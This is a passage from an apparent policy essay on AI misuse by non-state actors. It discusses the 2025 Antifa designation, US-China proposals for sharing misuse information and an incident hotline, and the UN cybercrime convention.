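The 1989 warning leaves room for a state to change its laws. A legislature can create a new offence, or let judges approve searches more quickly, without denying suspects a hearing. A government would come closer to the mistake of 1971 if it ordered AI providers to hand over the names of every customer who had asked about explosives.

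### Designating Antifa

On 22 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order designating Antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". Many far-left activists and local groups use the name Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", and some of them have committed violence. The order came twelve days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

The order called Antifa a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that sought to overthrow the government. It cited riots, assaults on immigration officers, and the publication of political opponents' personal details. It also alleged that Antifa recruited and trained young Americans while hiding its members' identities and its funding. It told federal agencies to investigate and dismantle illegal operations by Antifa or by "any person claiming to act on behalf of Antifa", and to pursue those who funded them.

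Critics objected that the president had no such power. Congress has authorised the secretary of state to designate foreign terrorist organisations, and knowingly giving one of them material support is a crime, but no statute creates an equivalent list for domestic groups. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support even for people who taught foreign groups peaceful skills, but said it was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. The constitution protects Americans' freedom to associate with one another, and the Court had held in 1982 that members of a group are liable for its violence only if they intended to further its illegal aims.

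They also doubted that there was an organisation to designate. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told Congress in 2020 that Antifa was a movement or an ideology rather than an organisation, though he added that the violence was real. Civil liberties groups feared that the label would affect protesters and donors who had nothing to do with violence. A presidential memorandum three days after the order added to that fear, because it listed "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the common threads in political violence.

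The government made one good point, that a movement without a membership list may still have leaders. But if a hidden organisation trains people and pays for attacks, it leaves evidence of particular payments and instructions, which prosecutors can use against the people involved without designating the group. In October 2025 they charged two people with providing material support to terrorists over a shooting at an immigration detention centre in Texas. They described the defendants as part of an Antifa cell, but the statute they used covers help with specified crimes and does not require a group to be designated.

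In November the State Department announced that it would list four European groups as foreign terrorist organisations. These were named groups accused of particular attacks. The department accused members of one, Antifa Ost in Germany, of attacking people they considered fascists. A foreign organisation can challenge its listing in an American court within 30 days. A movement with no officers has nobody to instruct a lawyer, so people harmed by the label can't challenge it until the government acts against them individually.

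Designating a loose group of AI misusers would cause similar problems. If a government listed ShinyHunters, the listing would cover an unconnected blackmailer who borrowed the name but miss a real affiliate who worked under another one. An AI provider can ban both for what they did with its model, whether or not the group is listed.

### Information and hotlines between rivals

Hammes noticed that private military companies could avoid regulation by moving abroad, or by dissolving and starting again under a new name, much as shipowners avoid it by registering vessels under another country's flag. AI misusers can do the same by switching to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan called this "safety arbitrage" and Zheng Lefeng called it "security arbitrage". Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings, an American think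 tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

Chan proposed that the two countries agree on common restrictions for cyber, chemical and biological uses of AI, and share information about people who try to misuse it. That could include their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and the individuals or groups who might be involved. He also wanted an emergency hotline. If a non-state group attacked one country and framed the other, officials could use the hotline to clear up the misunderstanding before either government retaliated.

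Zheng agreed with much of this but thought cooperation between two countries would not be enough. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, whereas AI models are cheap, easy to copy and mostly privately owned. Zheng therefore wanted the two countries to agree on a few limits first and then extend them through the United Nations. A third country also matters if a misuser rents a server there, and it may have few people able to investigate.

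Sharing technical patterns, such as the wording of a prompt that gets round a safeguard, should be fairly easy because it exposes nobody. Sharing names is riskier because a government may label a dissident a "threat actor", or may employ the hackers whose names it receives. An American company that gives Chinese police a name on modest evidence could send an innocent person to prison, so it needs to be far more certain before sharing a name than before banning a user.

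Governments have since taken up part of Chan's proposal. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. According to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, China said in its account of the summit that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

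The channel might not help with the faked attack in Chan's example. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would suit an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, once the developer knew its model was responsible. But if a non-state group disguised an attack, the two governments might not know whose model it had used. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert.

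The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement restrains the two armies but not criminals. In the same interview, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump also opposed global rules on AI at the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes Zheng's wider agreement unlikely for now.

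### The UN cybercrime convention

Police need another country's help to arrest someone there or read the logs on a server there. About 80 countries, including the United States, belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, but Russia and China do not. The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024. It requires members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud, whether or not the offender used AI. Its article on intimate images covers recordings that were private when made, so it probably would not cover the fakes that Grok made from public photographs.

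Members must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Critics fear that governments will use this against journalists and opponents, since some countries punish criticism of the state at least that heavily. A member may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That safeguard is valuable, but it works only if the country that receives the request is willing to use it.

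The convention is not yet in force. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the required 40 had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States had not signed. Governments had failed in January to agree on the role of civil society groups in meetings of the members, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). They were still due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp saw as another opening for Russia's attempts to control information.

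Russia proposed the convention and originally wanted it to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities". According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* (2026), the Russian government planned to send the narrower final text to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it had not yet published. Until 37 more countries ratify the convention, investigators who need evidence from Russia or China will have to rely on older agreements or the goodwill of the local police.
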